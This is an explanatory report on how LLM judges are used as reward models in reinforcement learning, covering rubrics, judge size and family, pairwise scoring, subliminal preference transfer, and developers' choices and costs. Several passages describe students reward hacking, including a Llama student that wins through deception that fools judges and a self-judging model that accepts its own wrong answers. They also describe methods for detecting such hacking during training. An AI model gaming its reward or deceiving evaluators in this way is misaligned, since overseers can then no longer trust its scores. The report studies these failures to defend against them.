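Giving the judge a reference answer without a rubric closed 7.8 points of the 12-point gap between the worst and best results. The information the judge has about a good answer therefore seems to matter more than whether it comes as a checklist. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that reference answers from leading models make weaker judges substantially more accurate, and that human-written references also improve stronger judges.

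Rubrics may also make up for a small judge. In another set of runs, Gunjal and colleagues compared four judges with and without them.

| Judge | 1–10 score alone (%) | With a rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 22.0 | 26.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 24.9 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 25.4 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 25.3 | 27.9 |

The smallest judge gained the most, and with a rubric it produced a better student than the two larger Qwen judges. This suggests either that judge size hardly matters here or that much of the variation is noise. The paper gives no margins of error for these runs.

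gpt-4o-mini also graded the students, and no people rated their answers. The runs lasted only 300 steps, so they may have ended before serious hacking began.

In a later, stricter test, Gunjal, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B students with rubrics, using either gpt-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the students with the same rubrics. Both reward judges come from OpenAI, so the comparison tests how much judge quality matters when the developer stays the same.

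Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the reward judge had just started crediting and measured what share the whole panel rejected. With gpt-4o-mini, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with gpt-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the damage, but the better judge here did more than that.

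Comparing parameter counts would not have identified the better judge. Before training, gpt-oss-20b agreed with the panel on 90% of medical criteria and gpt-oss-120b on 92%. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters agreed on only 62%, mostly because it gave credit too easily.

Both reward judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although gpt-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a claim that was only on the right topic. If a rubric for the new manager asks for a private conversation and a follow-up date, a judge like this might give full credit to a reply that never mentions a date. Splitting the criterion in two would remove the opportunity to give full credit for meeting only half of it.

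However accurate a judge is, it can reward only what the rubric contains. Strong judges preferred the trained student to the untrained model when they applied the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model when they judged without them. The trained student's answers were more complete, but the judges without rubrics rated them lower for factual accuracy, relevance, concision and overall quality. A rubric that mainly lists things to include rewards the student for including more, whether or not the answer improves. On individual criteria, the panel agreed with human graders about as well as people agree with each other, but the human graders did not settle which model's answers were better overall.

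### Spotting the damage during training

Calling three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the student itself. They put the rubric in the student's prompt, had it write answers, and then measured how probable the student found those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

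The gap is normally negative, and moves towards zero as the student learns to write without the rubric what it would write with the rubric in view. In all four runs it followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of them. The reward from gpt-4o-mini kept rising until almost the end of training, so it didn't show when the panel's scores had peaked. The gap can't be used to detect a bad rubric, however, because a student that has picked up the rubric's omissions will also score well.

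*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks reward hacking with a second judge that is stronger than the reward judge and from a different model family. Both judges grade the same answers every 20 steps, and a widening gap between their scores suggests hacking. A judge's constant preference for one model family would not widen the gap, but a preference that changed with the student's style could, causing a false alarm. To reduce hacking, the method hides a random part of the rubric at each step, so the student never trains on exactly the same list of criteria twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts.

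### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Comparing pairs of answers did not solve the problem in Liu and colleagues' study. Because pairwise training took about six times as long, they tried it with only one student, Llama 3.1 8B, and with 8B judges. The reasoning judge agreed with the standard on 94.8% of test pairs, and the non-reasoning judge on 90.0%. Training with the non-reasoning judge again led to severe hacking, and with the reasoning judge, again to high scores through deception.

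This time the deception was more effective. GPT-4.1 preferred the student to its opponent on 91% of ArenaHard's creative-writing prompts and 86% of its hard prompts. The student trained on single scores had won 39% of the hard prompts. These figures include the benchmark's usual correction for length and formatting. Without it, the student won 99% and 97%.

Whitehouse and colleagues found moderate gains from comparisons on open-ended tasks. They trained the student on 1,000 real user prompts and used an untrained copy of the same 1.7B Qwen model as the judge.

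| How the judge scored answers | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | ArenaHard, hard prompts (%) | ArenaHard, creative writing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| One at a time | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Each against one random pivot | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| All groups of three | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Comparing all pairs beat single scores by 2 to 4 points on every test. Groups of three helped further only on the hard prompts, and the margins of error on ArenaHard are about 1 to 2 points. The AlpacaEval figures are length-corrected. GPT-4o judged AlpacaEval and GPT-4.1 judged ArenaHard, and the paper reports no human ratings. These win rates are far lower than the deceptive Llama student's, and nothing suggests that this student was also deceptive, but a win rate from GPT-4.1 can't rule that out.

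The method of converting verdicts into rewards also matters. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) changed only this method for students that write long documents, keeping the judge, training data and number of steps the same. After one pass through the data, ranking answers in a small tournament gave an overall score of 52.3, against 46.3 for pairwise comparison, the best of the other methods. Pairwise comparison reached only 50.6 after a second pass. The tournament also avoids comparing every pair. *ArenaRL* gives a reason to expect such gains: noise in single scores can hide real differences between similarly good answers.

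*Tournament Style RL* provides better evidence because people compared the outputs without knowing their source. Its reward is the share of wins against fixed reference answers, so with ten references one wrong verdict changes the reward by only 0.1. In tests on four subjective tasks with two models, this method clearly outperformed existing ones, and the human comparisons agreed. The references need to cover a wide range of quality, or every answer in a group may beat all of them and earn the same reward.

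### Judges trained to match people

Written reasoning can make a judge worse at predicting what people like. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum and used readers' votes to decide which story in each pair was better. The best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the readers on 73% of pairs. Small models trained on the votes reached 78%, but only 72% when they also learned to write out reasoning copied from GPT-4.1.

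This is consistent with the benefit of reasoning in Liu and colleagues' study, because the judges had different targets. Liu and colleagues' judges had to match a reasoning model's scores, so copying that model's reasoning helped, whereas the story judges had to match readers, who may like a story for different reasons than GPT-4.1 does. In Fein and colleagues' tests, the trained judges that gave a verdict without reasoning also didn't improve significantly with size, and a model with about a billion parameters did roughly as well as a larger one.

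Another approach keeps training the judge alongside the student, using the student's latest answers. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), the judge estimates the probability that an answer comes from a collection of good examples, and the student's only reward is this estimate. On abstracts for medical research grants, the student was better than strong models from leading developers at passing its abstracts off as real, both to language-model judges and to human experts. The experts' verdicts show that the student had learned more than how to fool one judge, although a convincing abstract may still describe a poor project.

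Fein and colleagues also had one of their trained judges rank stories that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote, with many stories for each of 40 prompts. When 46 people compared the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked stories for a prompt, they preferred the higher-ranked one only 56.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same judge had agreed with readers on 78% of the human-written pairs in the test set, so it was much less accurate on stories written by language models, which are what it would score in training.

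## Training runs repeated with a judge from another family

Most comparisons of reward judges are hard to interpret because changing a judge's family usually changes its size and accuracy too. Wang came closer to a fair test by training with similarly sized judges from three families, but the judges still differed in how well they marked arithmetic. The most direct test of the usual advice is to repeat a training run with another judge and change nothing else. Kim and Choi did this on a large scale, but their task was very unlike advising a new manager.

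### A preference hidden in the scores

Kim and Choi studied subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. In earlier experiments, students trained on a teacher's number sequences or code acquired the teacher's traits, even after researchers had filtered the data. Kim and Choi's students had only the judge's scores to learn from, rather than text written by a teacher.

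The students were a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion. For each prompt, the student wrote eight lists of either invented words or numbers with two decimal places. The judge was the student's own model with an added preference for one animal. This preference came from a prompt ("You love elephants") in half the settings and from fine-tuning on 400 examples in the other half. A list that broke the rules, for example by containing the animal's name, got the lowest reward in its group. There were 48 settings, which combined two students, two kinds of list, two kinds of judge and six pairs of animals.

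The judge never gave a verdict on a list. The reward was the log-probability that the judge assigned to it:

r = log p(list | prompt)

A list therefore earned more if the judge would have been more likely to write it.

Training can change which animal a student favours for reasons unrelated to the judge, so each run had a twin. Both twins started from the same weights and trained on the same prompts for 80 steps, but one had a judge that liked sloths, say, and the other a judge that liked lemurs. The researchers measured each student's leaning as the average log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur" in answers to 40 questions about its preferences. The amount of transfer is

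S = ½ × (change in leaning with the sloth judge − change in leaning with the lemur judge)

In one Llama setting with numbers, the leaning fell by an average of 0.59 with the sloth judge and 0.77 with the lemur judge over eight pairs of runs. Both students moved towards lemurs, but the sloth judge's student moved less, so S is 0.09. Without the twin for comparison, the sloth judge would have appeared to teach a preference for lemurs.

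Transfer was statistically clear in 17 of the 48 settings at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning about one in twenty such findings should be false. An eighteenth passed the researchers' looser threshold of 10%. Two settings had dropped out because too few lists followed the rules. In all 18 settings that passed, the student moved in its judge's direction. Six of these used numbers, which can't spell any part of an animal's name.

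The effect is small. S averaged 0.035 in the successful settings, so the relative probability of the two animal names differed between twins by a factor of e^(2 × 0.035), or about 1.07. If one twin chose each animal half the time, the other would choose its judge's favourite about 52% of the time.

To confirm that the scores carried the preference, Kim and Choi split the reward into the part that both judges agreed on and the part on which they differed. They then trained on

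r = shared part + α × between-judge part

With α = 1 this is the original reward, and with α = 0 both twins get the same reward. In the two settings tested, removing the between-judge part cut S from 0.073 to −0.034 and from 0.089 to 0.004, while the students moved about as far from their starting points as before. The between-judge part made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance, so someone auditing the judge's average behaviour would almost certainly miss it.

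### Four conditions for transfer

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, which they call emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour.

Emission means that the preference shows up in the judge's scores, which happened in 45 of the 46 remaining settings. Judges tended to favour invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. For numbers, the animal's name changed how much the judge preferred large numbers to small ones. These number preferences had little to do with liking the animal. They stayed much the same when the researchers replaced "You love" with "You hate" in the prompt (correlations of 0.86 for Llama and 0.75 for Qwen).

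Absorption means that the lists the judge favours are ones that move this particular student. Making a list more likely changes weights that also affect what the student says about animals. For the first training step,

change in S ≈ learning rate × Σ d · k

The sum runs over the student's lists, where d is half the difference between the two judges' advantages for a list, and k is how much more probable the list becomes when the student is nudged towards the first animal. The student moves towards the judge's animal if the judge favours lists with a high k, and away from it if the judge favours lists with a low k. In a Llama setting with elephants, tigers and numbers, d and k had a correlation of −0.42, and the student whose judge liked elephants seemed to shift slightly towards tigers, though not by a statistically clear amount.

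In the transfer stage, these small pushes have to add up over 80 steps while the student's lists keep changing. In some settings the correlation between d and k reversed during those steps. Finally, in the behaviour stage, the new leaning has to change the student's answers, and it rarely did. The researchers sampled answers in 12 settings and saw the choice of animal shift in two, but neither shift remains significant after correction for the number of tests.

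### Judges that like rudeness

An animal preference is harmless, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges whose prompts told them to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. The prompts for the twins' judges told them to love being polite, gentle or neutral. As before, the students wrote only invented words and numbers, and each judge was the same model as its student. The experiment covered 12 settings, with 40 pairs of runs in each.

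Six settings showed clear transfer at the end of training, but in two of them the student moved away from its judge's disposition. The effect was strongest in a Qwen student whose judge favored harshness. That student became more inclined to describe itself as harsh. Even when students moved with the judge, their choice of description shifted by at most one percentage point, which is far too little for a user to notice. The finding is still worrying because the disposition appeared in no rubric and in none of the student's text, and nobody knows how large the effect would become in a longer run.

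### Replacing the judge

Kim and Choi then repeated the animal experiments with different judges. In all 46 settings, they used a judge built on the small Qwen model for the Llama student and one built on the small Llama model for the Qwen student. In eight settings where the student's own model had succeeded as the judge, they also tried 8-billion-parameter judges from both families.

The table's second column shows how closely each judge's preferences among the lists matched those of the student's own judge. The ranges cover both students and both ways of giving the judge its preference.

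| Judge built on | Correlation with the student's own judge | Settings trained | Settings with clear transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own model | 1 (by definition) | 46 | 18 |
| A small model from the other family | 0.02–0.04 | 46 | 0 |
| An 8B model from the student's family | 0.01–0.12 | 8 | 0 |
| An 8B model from the other family | 0.02–0.12 | 8 | 0 |

The small judges from the other family still had clear animal preferences, but they favoured different lists, and no setting met the criterion for transfer.

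The zero in that row is weaker evidence than it looks, because each swapped setting had only eight pairs of runs, whereas every success with the student's own model had at least 16. With eight pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008, which is too large for one setting to pass on its own after correction for 46 tests. The pooled averages given earlier (0.016 against 0.002) don't have this problem. Over the same settings and random seeds, transfer was 0.010 higher with the student's own model (interval 0.006 to 0.014), with more weight on the more precise settings. With equal weights, the difference was 0.011, but its interval just included zero.

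The 8B Qwen judge's preferences were almost unrelated to the small Qwen judge's, and hardly closer to them than the 8B Llama judge's were. This suggests that a shared family is not enough to make two judges favour the same lists. None of the eight settings with a larger judge from the student's family showed clear transfer. The experiment therefore supports avoiding a judge built on the student's own model much more than it supports the usual advice to avoid the student's whole family. However, eight settings are few, and Kim and Choi did not test a different model of the same family and size as the student.

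A judge's preference does not always transfer to the student, even when the two share a model. In three Llama settings, the researchers fine-tuned new judges on comparisons that named both animals in the same words and reversed only the preference. These judges learned the preference, but their students did not. S averaged −0.017, compared with 0.023 for the original judges with the same seeds.

Some preferences may still transfer between families. Judges from both families favoured the letters in their animal's name. When Llama judges trained Qwen students on word lists, transfer was tiny but greater in the settings where the judge's scores pushed harder towards the animal (a correlation of 0.84 across ten settings), largely because of those letters. With numbers instead of words, the two families shared no such cue, and the correlation was much weaker. By analogy, switching families should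 remove preferences peculiar to one judge but not those that most models share, such as a preference for long or polished answers.

### Rewarding answers that another model would have written

Kim and Choi's reward is higher for text the judge would be likely to write. With nonsense lists this produces only side effects, but with real questions it could improve the student if the judge writes better. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) trained students this way on ordinary requests. A second model, the verifier, assigned a probability to each token of the student's answer, and more probable tokens received higher rewards. Tokens in the same answer could therefore have different advantages, unlike in ordinary GRPO.

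For whole answers, the average reward is

average of log p(answer) = −KL(student ‖ verifier) − H(student)

where p is the verifier's probability, KL measures how far the student's distribution of answers is from the verifier's, and H is the entropy of the student's answers, or how varied they are. The student can raise its reward by writing more like the verifier or by varying its answers less. If the verifier is a copy of the untrained student, KL starts at zero and can't improve, so the reward can rise only if the answers become less varied. Kim and Choi saw signs of this. When the judge was the student's own model, its scores were almost the same as the student's own log-probabilities (correlations of 0.98 or more), and in the Llama settings they examined with fine-tuned judges, the student's writing ended up less varied than with the other family's judge.

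The table compares rewards for a Qwen2.5 student with 0.5 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the answers to 805 AlpacaEval prompts. The win rates are averages across the two judges, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

| Source of the reward | Win rate against the untrained student (%) | Win rate against Qwen's instruction-tuned version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A verifier with random weights | 55.8 | 22.8 |
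| The student's confidence in its own answer | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| The student's own model as verifier | 63.0 | 25.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B as verifier | 70.0 | 34.0 |

The Gemma verifier clearly did better than the student's own model, and the algebra explains why a model gains little from its own approval. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of family from that of size, because the largest Gemma verifiers had about 4 billion parameters and the largest Qwen verifier had 1.5 billion. A Gemma verifier with 270 million parameters beat only the random verifier, even though it came from another family. However, moving to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen verifier brought no further gain, which hints that size isn't the whole explanation. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen verifier would have helped to settle the question.

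The confidence row deserves less weight than the others because Gorbett and Shirazi report results for that method but say in their discussion of limitations that they did not run it directly. The random verifier is a useful control because it shows that nearly half of the apparent gain from the student's own model could come from training on almost any signal.

This kind of reward also teaches the student the verifier's style, good or bad. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that a student could drift towards this style, although they did not see this in their short runs. A developer who used Gemma as an outside verifier would get a student that writes more like Gemma, so they should not also use Gemma to evaluate it.

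### Judges that can consult a reference

A judge's own preferences have less room to affect its scores when it can compare the student's work with a correct solution. In *DRT*, GPT-5.1 wrote both the examples that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen student first imitated and the reference solutions for reinforcement learning. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen judge compared each reference with the student's solution and counted how many of the reference's steps the student had reproduced, and how many of those reproduced steps rested on unsupported claims. A correct final answer earned the main reward, a wrong one earned partial credit for matching steps, and useful extra steps earned a bonus.

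After the imitation stage, the student averaged 61.7% on five reasoning tests. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format and the final answer raised this to 64.5%. Adding the judge's step counts raised it to 67.2%, a gain of 2.7 points from the judge's work beyond checking the final answer. The researchers also tried other reward judges. Judges from two other families gave much the same advantages as the Qwen judge, so replacing it was unlikely to change the final accuracy much unless the remaining disagreements were systematically harmful.

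The set-up already follows the usual advice to use a judge from another family, because a Qwen judge is unrelated to GPT-5.1. But as with the dental hygiene feedback, the student still earns reward for resembling the data generator when the generator writes the references, whichever judge is used.

*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, the study of caregivers for people with dementia, had no reference answers. The Qwen judge's scores for whole conversations made up only part of the reward. Fixed rules supplied the rest, based on how a simulated patient's distress and resistance changed after each reply. For the rescoring with DeepSeek mentioned earlier, the researchers sampled ten conversations from the finished student for each of 200 scenarios and had both judges score them. The judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.91, and they disagreed about safety in 47 of the 2,000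 conversations.

The researchers conclude from this that the ranking behind the training signal "would reproduce under a different training judge". This is a prediction, because they did not repeat the training. It also rests on a correlation across all 2,000 conversations. Like the test-set agreement discussed earlier, that correlation can be high even if the judges disagree about which of ten conversations on the same scenario to reinforce.

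Rescoring only the finished student could also miss a phrase that Qwen overrates if training had taught the student to use it in every conversation, because the bonus would raise every score equally and leave the rank correlation unchanged. The judges' scores differed by only 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This limits the size of such a bonus but doesn't rule one out, since DeepSeek may be more generous in other ways. Rescoring the student from before training as well would show whether Qwen's scores had risen more than DeepSeek's.

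The researchers found no sign of family bias in the largest disagreements, but the Qwen judge was somewhat more lenient about condescending language, such as calling the patient "dear". This accounted for 28% of those disagreements. Training with the Qwen judge would therefore do less to discourage the habit in the student. Training still improved the student, since ten annotators, six of them caregivers, consistently preferred its replies to those of the baselines. It is unknown whether a DeepSeek judge would have produced a better or worse student.

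### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Kim and Choi looked for a shift of a few hundredths in a log-probability, which was detectable only with the twin runs. *DRT* counted correct answers, and that count could stay the same even if the student's preferences changed. Gorbett and Shirazi measured which answers other judges preferred, so the verifier's writing ability could easily outweigh any effect specific to its family.

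The type of reward also matters. A log-probability is fine-grained enough that a tiny preference can change the order of eight lists. In two of Kim and Choi's settings, the order alone was enough for transfer, since replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference. Whole-number scores would often round such a preference away, although it could still break a tie between equally good answers. A hidden preference has even less room to affect the scores of a judge that can see a reference solution. None of these studies tested whether a hidden preference transfers through ordinary verdicts on open-ended answers.

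Nor did any of them vary the relation between the judge and the data generator, which is what the usual advice is about. Kim and Choi's twin design would suit that question. Researchers could train one student on data from model A and another on data from model B, then train copies of each with A as the judge and with B as the judge, and have people rate the results. If Q(A, B) is the quality of the student with A's data and B as its judge, the effect of using related judges is

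½ × [ Q(A, A) − Q(A, B) + Q(B, B) − Q(B, A) ]

A negative result would mean that related judges train worse students. If one judge is better overall, its advantage cancels out because each judge trains both students. The experiment needs only four reinforcement learning runs for each random seed, but an effect as small as the one Kim and Choi measured would take many seeds to detect.

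## Which judges developers use, and what they cost

Developers have had to choose reward judges without an experiment like that. The table shows four of their choices, taken from technical reports and product documentation.

| Student | Who wrote its training examples | Judge | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, 2026) | Kimi K2, Kimi K2 Thinking and in-house models | Generative reward models, base model not named | The student's work, with rubrics for that kind of task |
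| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | Kimi K1.5 and in-house models | Kimi K2 | Pairs of answers, with rubrics |
| Olmo 3 Think (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) | Mostly Qwen models and DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3 32B | One answer, sometimes with a reference |
| o4-mini, trained further by OpenAI's customers | None needed, since o4-mini is already trained | One of nine OpenAI models | Whatever the customer puts in the prompt |

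Kimi K2 and Olmo 3 are the two cases that name both the judge and the models that wrote the training examples. In both, the judge is related to at least one of those models, which goes against the usual advice.

### A model that judges itself

Kimi K2, an open-weight model, scored its own answers on tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained it as a critic on public and in-house preference data. The critic compared pairs of answers using rubrics. Some rubrics set out the values Moonshot wants in an assistant, some were rules against reward hacking, and Moonshot's staff wrote others for particular kinds of request. The critic could weigh most of the rubrics against its own judgement, so any preferences it already had could affect its comparisons.

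Moonshot's main argument for this method is that the judge improves along with the student. During reinforcement learning, the student also worked on problems with checkable solutions, and Moonshot kept training the judge on the student's latest answers to them. A self-judge also needs no access to another company's model. For a developer whose model is among the strongest open ones, an outside judge might be weaker, or available only from a competitor.

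The experiments described earlier give this argument some support. Zhou's small Qwen student judged itself without any such anchor and learned to write wrong answers that it then accepted. Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented a similar collapse by showing the judge the true answer on 1% of the prompts. But both experiments used maths problems, so they didn't test Moonshot's much larger assumption that a critic trained to spot wrong solutions also gets better at judging, say, whether advice to a new manager is tactful.

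*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends the approach from chat to agents that write code, search the web or produce documents. Moonshot adds the judges' scores to an automatic check where one exists. The judges score qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, level of detail and visual appeal. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to keep the student from exploiting a single set of preferences. This protects against flaws in any one rubric, but if the same model applies them all, its own preferences affect every score.

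Where the report describes its rewards, it doesn't say which model these judges are built on, although it names Kimi K2 as the judge for one set of visual puzzles. If the general judges are also built on K2, they are related to both the student and the data generator. Moonshot has since released a larger model, and the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) also mentions reinforcement learning on general tasks.

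Researchers have also tried self-judging on a much smaller scale. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote answers to general instructions, then read them in pairs and scored each from 0 to 10. The paper reports that this worked well and reaches similar conclusions with an 8-billion-parameter student. The researchers expect further gains from training the judge on the student's own answers, as Moonshot does, but have not yet tried this on open-ended tasks.

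### An outside judge that also wrote training data

The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 Think with a judge from another developer, Qwen3 32B, which it ran on its own machines. About 20% of the reinforcement learning prompts were general chat, and the judge scored the answers to these from 0 to 1 without reasoning first.

The judge, Qwen3 32B, is unrelated to Olmo but wrote some of its earlier training data. Olmo first learned to imitate DeepSeek R1's answers on chat and safety prompts, and those of QwQ 32B, another Qwen model, on most of the maths, programming and precise-instruction prompts. It then trained by DPO on 200,000 pairs in which Qwen3 32B had written every preferred answer.

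This may matter less than it seems, because a much smaller Qwen3 model wrote the rejected answers. Any style the two models share appeared on both sides of each pair, so DPO did little to reinforce it in the student. The Allen Institute chose the pairs to differ in the quality of their reasoning. It says it did not use its earlier method, in which a judge picks the better of several models' answers, because few models with openly readable reasoning were available to supply a varied pool.

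Olmo's results don't show whether the related judge did any harm. The 32-billion-parameter student's win rate on AlpacaEval was 78.6% after DPO, 74.2% after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and 69.1% after 2,300 steps. The 7-billion-parameter student's rose slightly, from 50.6% to 52.1%. The larger student may have learned to write answers that Qwen scored highly but the benchmark's judge didn't. But most of the training was on maths, programming and precise instructions, which could also have made the student worse at chat. Repeating the run with another judge would separate these explanations, but a run this size is expensive.

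Olmo 3 and both Kimi models also differ from ordinary GRPO in a way that affects how much favouritism matters. They subtract the group's average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)

In the earlier example, where a judge gives one of four equally good answers 6.1 and the others 6, leaving out the division reduces the favoured answer's advantage from 1.73 to 0.075. The bias still pushes the student in the wrong direction, but much less strongly than real differences in quality do on other questions. Experiments with ordinary GRPO may therefore overstate how much a slight family preference would affect these developers' models.

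### A judge built for the purpose

DeepSeek trained a model specifically to judge, starting from Google's Gemma 2 27B (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*). Given a question and one or more answers, the judge writes its own principles for that question, criticises the answers against them, and scores each answer from 1 to 10.

The training used answers whose ranking or score was already known. The researchers first sampled many critiques and kept those that led to the right result, leaving out questions that the model always judged correctly. They then used GRPO with a reward of 1 if the judge scored the best answer highest and −1 otherwise. When there was only one answer, the judge had to match its known score.

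A preliminary test shows why they concentrated on principles. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, the original Gemma model scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with filtered principles from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's scores changed much less, at 76.1%, 75.9% and 77.8% in the same three conditions. The filter kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, so the scores with filtered principles show what a judge could achieve if it were given good principles instead of having to find them unaided.

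The finished judge can also vote, which means scoring the same answers several times in shuffled order and adding up the scores. Thirty-two votes on a scale of 1 to 10 give totals from 32 to 320, which separates answers that would tie on a single score. The average vote also estimates the expected score described at the start, so a developer can get a finer reward even if the judge's token probabilities are hidden. The paper reports that extra votes improved the 27-billion-parameter judge more than switching to larger models of up to 671 billion parameters did. But these results come from benchmarks for judges, and Liu, Yu and colleagues found that agreement on a test set did not reliably predict what happened when a student trained against the judge.

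A purpose-built judge's model family is also harder to define. DeepSeek trained this one from a Google base model, so it could share preferences with either company's models.

### Judges in a commercial service

Customers of OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service have had less freedom. They supply prompts and a grader, and OpenAI runs the training. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed o4-mini as the only model they could train. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a similar service, with o4-mini generally available and GPT-5 in private preview.

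OpenAI's *Graders* lists the nine models a customer can use as a grader. OpenAI made all of them, and one is o4-mini itself. A grader can also be a Python program, but the program has no network access, so it can't call another company's judge. The customer can therefore follow the rule against using the same model as student and judge, but not the rule against using models from the same family.

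The customer does control the judge's prompt, which can include a reference answer, a rubric or any other information stored with the question. The judge returns its reasoning and a number, and if its reply contains no number, the score is 0. The documentation recommends scores on a scale over pass or fail, and suggests showing the judge examples of great, fair and poor answers. It also advises comparing the judge's scores with those of human experts to detect reward hacking.

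### What the disclosures leave out

These accounts show what developers considered good enough, but they seldom compare judges. A model's good performance is weak evidence that its judge was good, because the base model, the imitation data and the checkable tasks also contribute. Developers also have little reason to publish failed runs.

*QUEST* (2026), which trained agents to write research reports, includes one of the few comparisons of judges. The researchers took 45 open-ended tasks with three candidate reports each and replaced their Qwen3 4B judge with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The two judges ranked the reports identically on 28 tasks, disagreed about one pair on 12, and disagreed about two pairs on 5. Overall, they disagreed about 22 of 135 pairs, or 16%.

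The researchers conclude that the choice of judge affects some close cases but not their overall comparisons. That conclusion is reasonable for comparing finished systems, but they rescored existing reports and did not repeat the training. Close cases may be more common among one student's answers to the same prompt. The judge's input had a more obvious effect. In an early test without a reference report, about half of the answers scored close to 1, leaving little to distinguish them. QUEST therefore has the judge separately score a reference report on the same rubric to anchor the scale.

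Missing information can also hide a relationship between a judge and a data generator. Moonshot's "in-house expert models" wrote some of the data for both Kimi models, and outsiders don't know what the expert models were trained on. If any of them were trained on another company's outputs, a judge from that company would be less independent than it appears.

### The number of calls

A training step with 64 prompts and eight answers per prompt produces 512 answers to score. The number of judge calls depends mostly on the scoring format.

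| Scoring format | Calls per step | Calls in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All eight answers in one call | 64 | 32,000 |
| One answer at a time | 512 | 256,000 |
| One answer at a time, three judges | 1,536 | 768,000 |
| Every pair, in one order | 1,792 | 896,000 |
| All eight answers in one call, 32 votes | 2,048 | 1,024,000 |
| Every pair, in both orders | 3,584 | 1,792,000 |
| Ten rubric items, each in its own call | 5,120 | 2,560,000 |

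Calls also differ in length. Suppose the instructions and question take up 400 tokens and each answer 600, and a provider charges $1 per million tokens that the judge reads and $5 per million that it writes. Without reasoning, 500 steps would cost about $256 with single scores and $1,434 with every pair in one order. If the judge writes 500 tokens of reasoning per call, the totals rise to about $896 and $3,674. At these illustrative prices, adding reasoning to single scores costs less than switching to pairs. Developers who run the judge on their own machines use computing time instead of paying per token, and Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training with pairs took about six times as long.

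The judge accounts for less of the total cost when the student reasons at length. Olmo 3's answers averaged 14,628 tokens including the reasoning, while its judge could write at most 2,048 tokens per verdict, or 14% as many. Comparing every pair in a group of eight answers would take 3.5 verdicts per answer, which could raise the judge's output to about half of the student's. Chat answers are probably shorter than Olmo's average, so the judge's share would be higher for them.

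### Access, changing versions and privacy

OpenAI's grader returns a number without the token probabilities needed to calculate an expected score. Customers could ask for decimals, but the judge may still return mostly a few round values. The service has no setting for averaging repeated votes, though customers could approximate this by combining several copies of the same grader, at a higher cost.

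Providers can also shut down the judges they host. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for four of the nine permitted judges, including o4-mini, the only model customers could train on the service. Their fine-tuned versions of o4-mini have the same shutdown date. OpenAI says it will shut down o3 on December 11 and the remaining four judges, which are versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on January 14, 2027. Existing customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs after January 6, so it no longer makes sense to base a new project on this service.

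OpenAI announced the January shutdowns on October 14, three months ahead. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. Developers planning a long project therefore can't count on the full notice period.

Shutdowns also make published results harder to reproduce. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as a training judge for factual questions. The judge saw the correct answer, and only a verdict of "correct" earned a reward. The researchers warn that a weaker judge might accept long but wrong answers and so encourage reward hacking. After January 14, anyone repeating the experiment will probably need another judge, and if their results differ, they won't know whether the new judge is the cause.

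If a judge has to change during a project, the developer can score a saved set of answers with both the old judge and the new one. The answers should come from the current student, and each prompt should have several, so that the developer can compare advantages as well as raw scores. Developers can avoid a forced change by keeping a copy of an open-weight judge.

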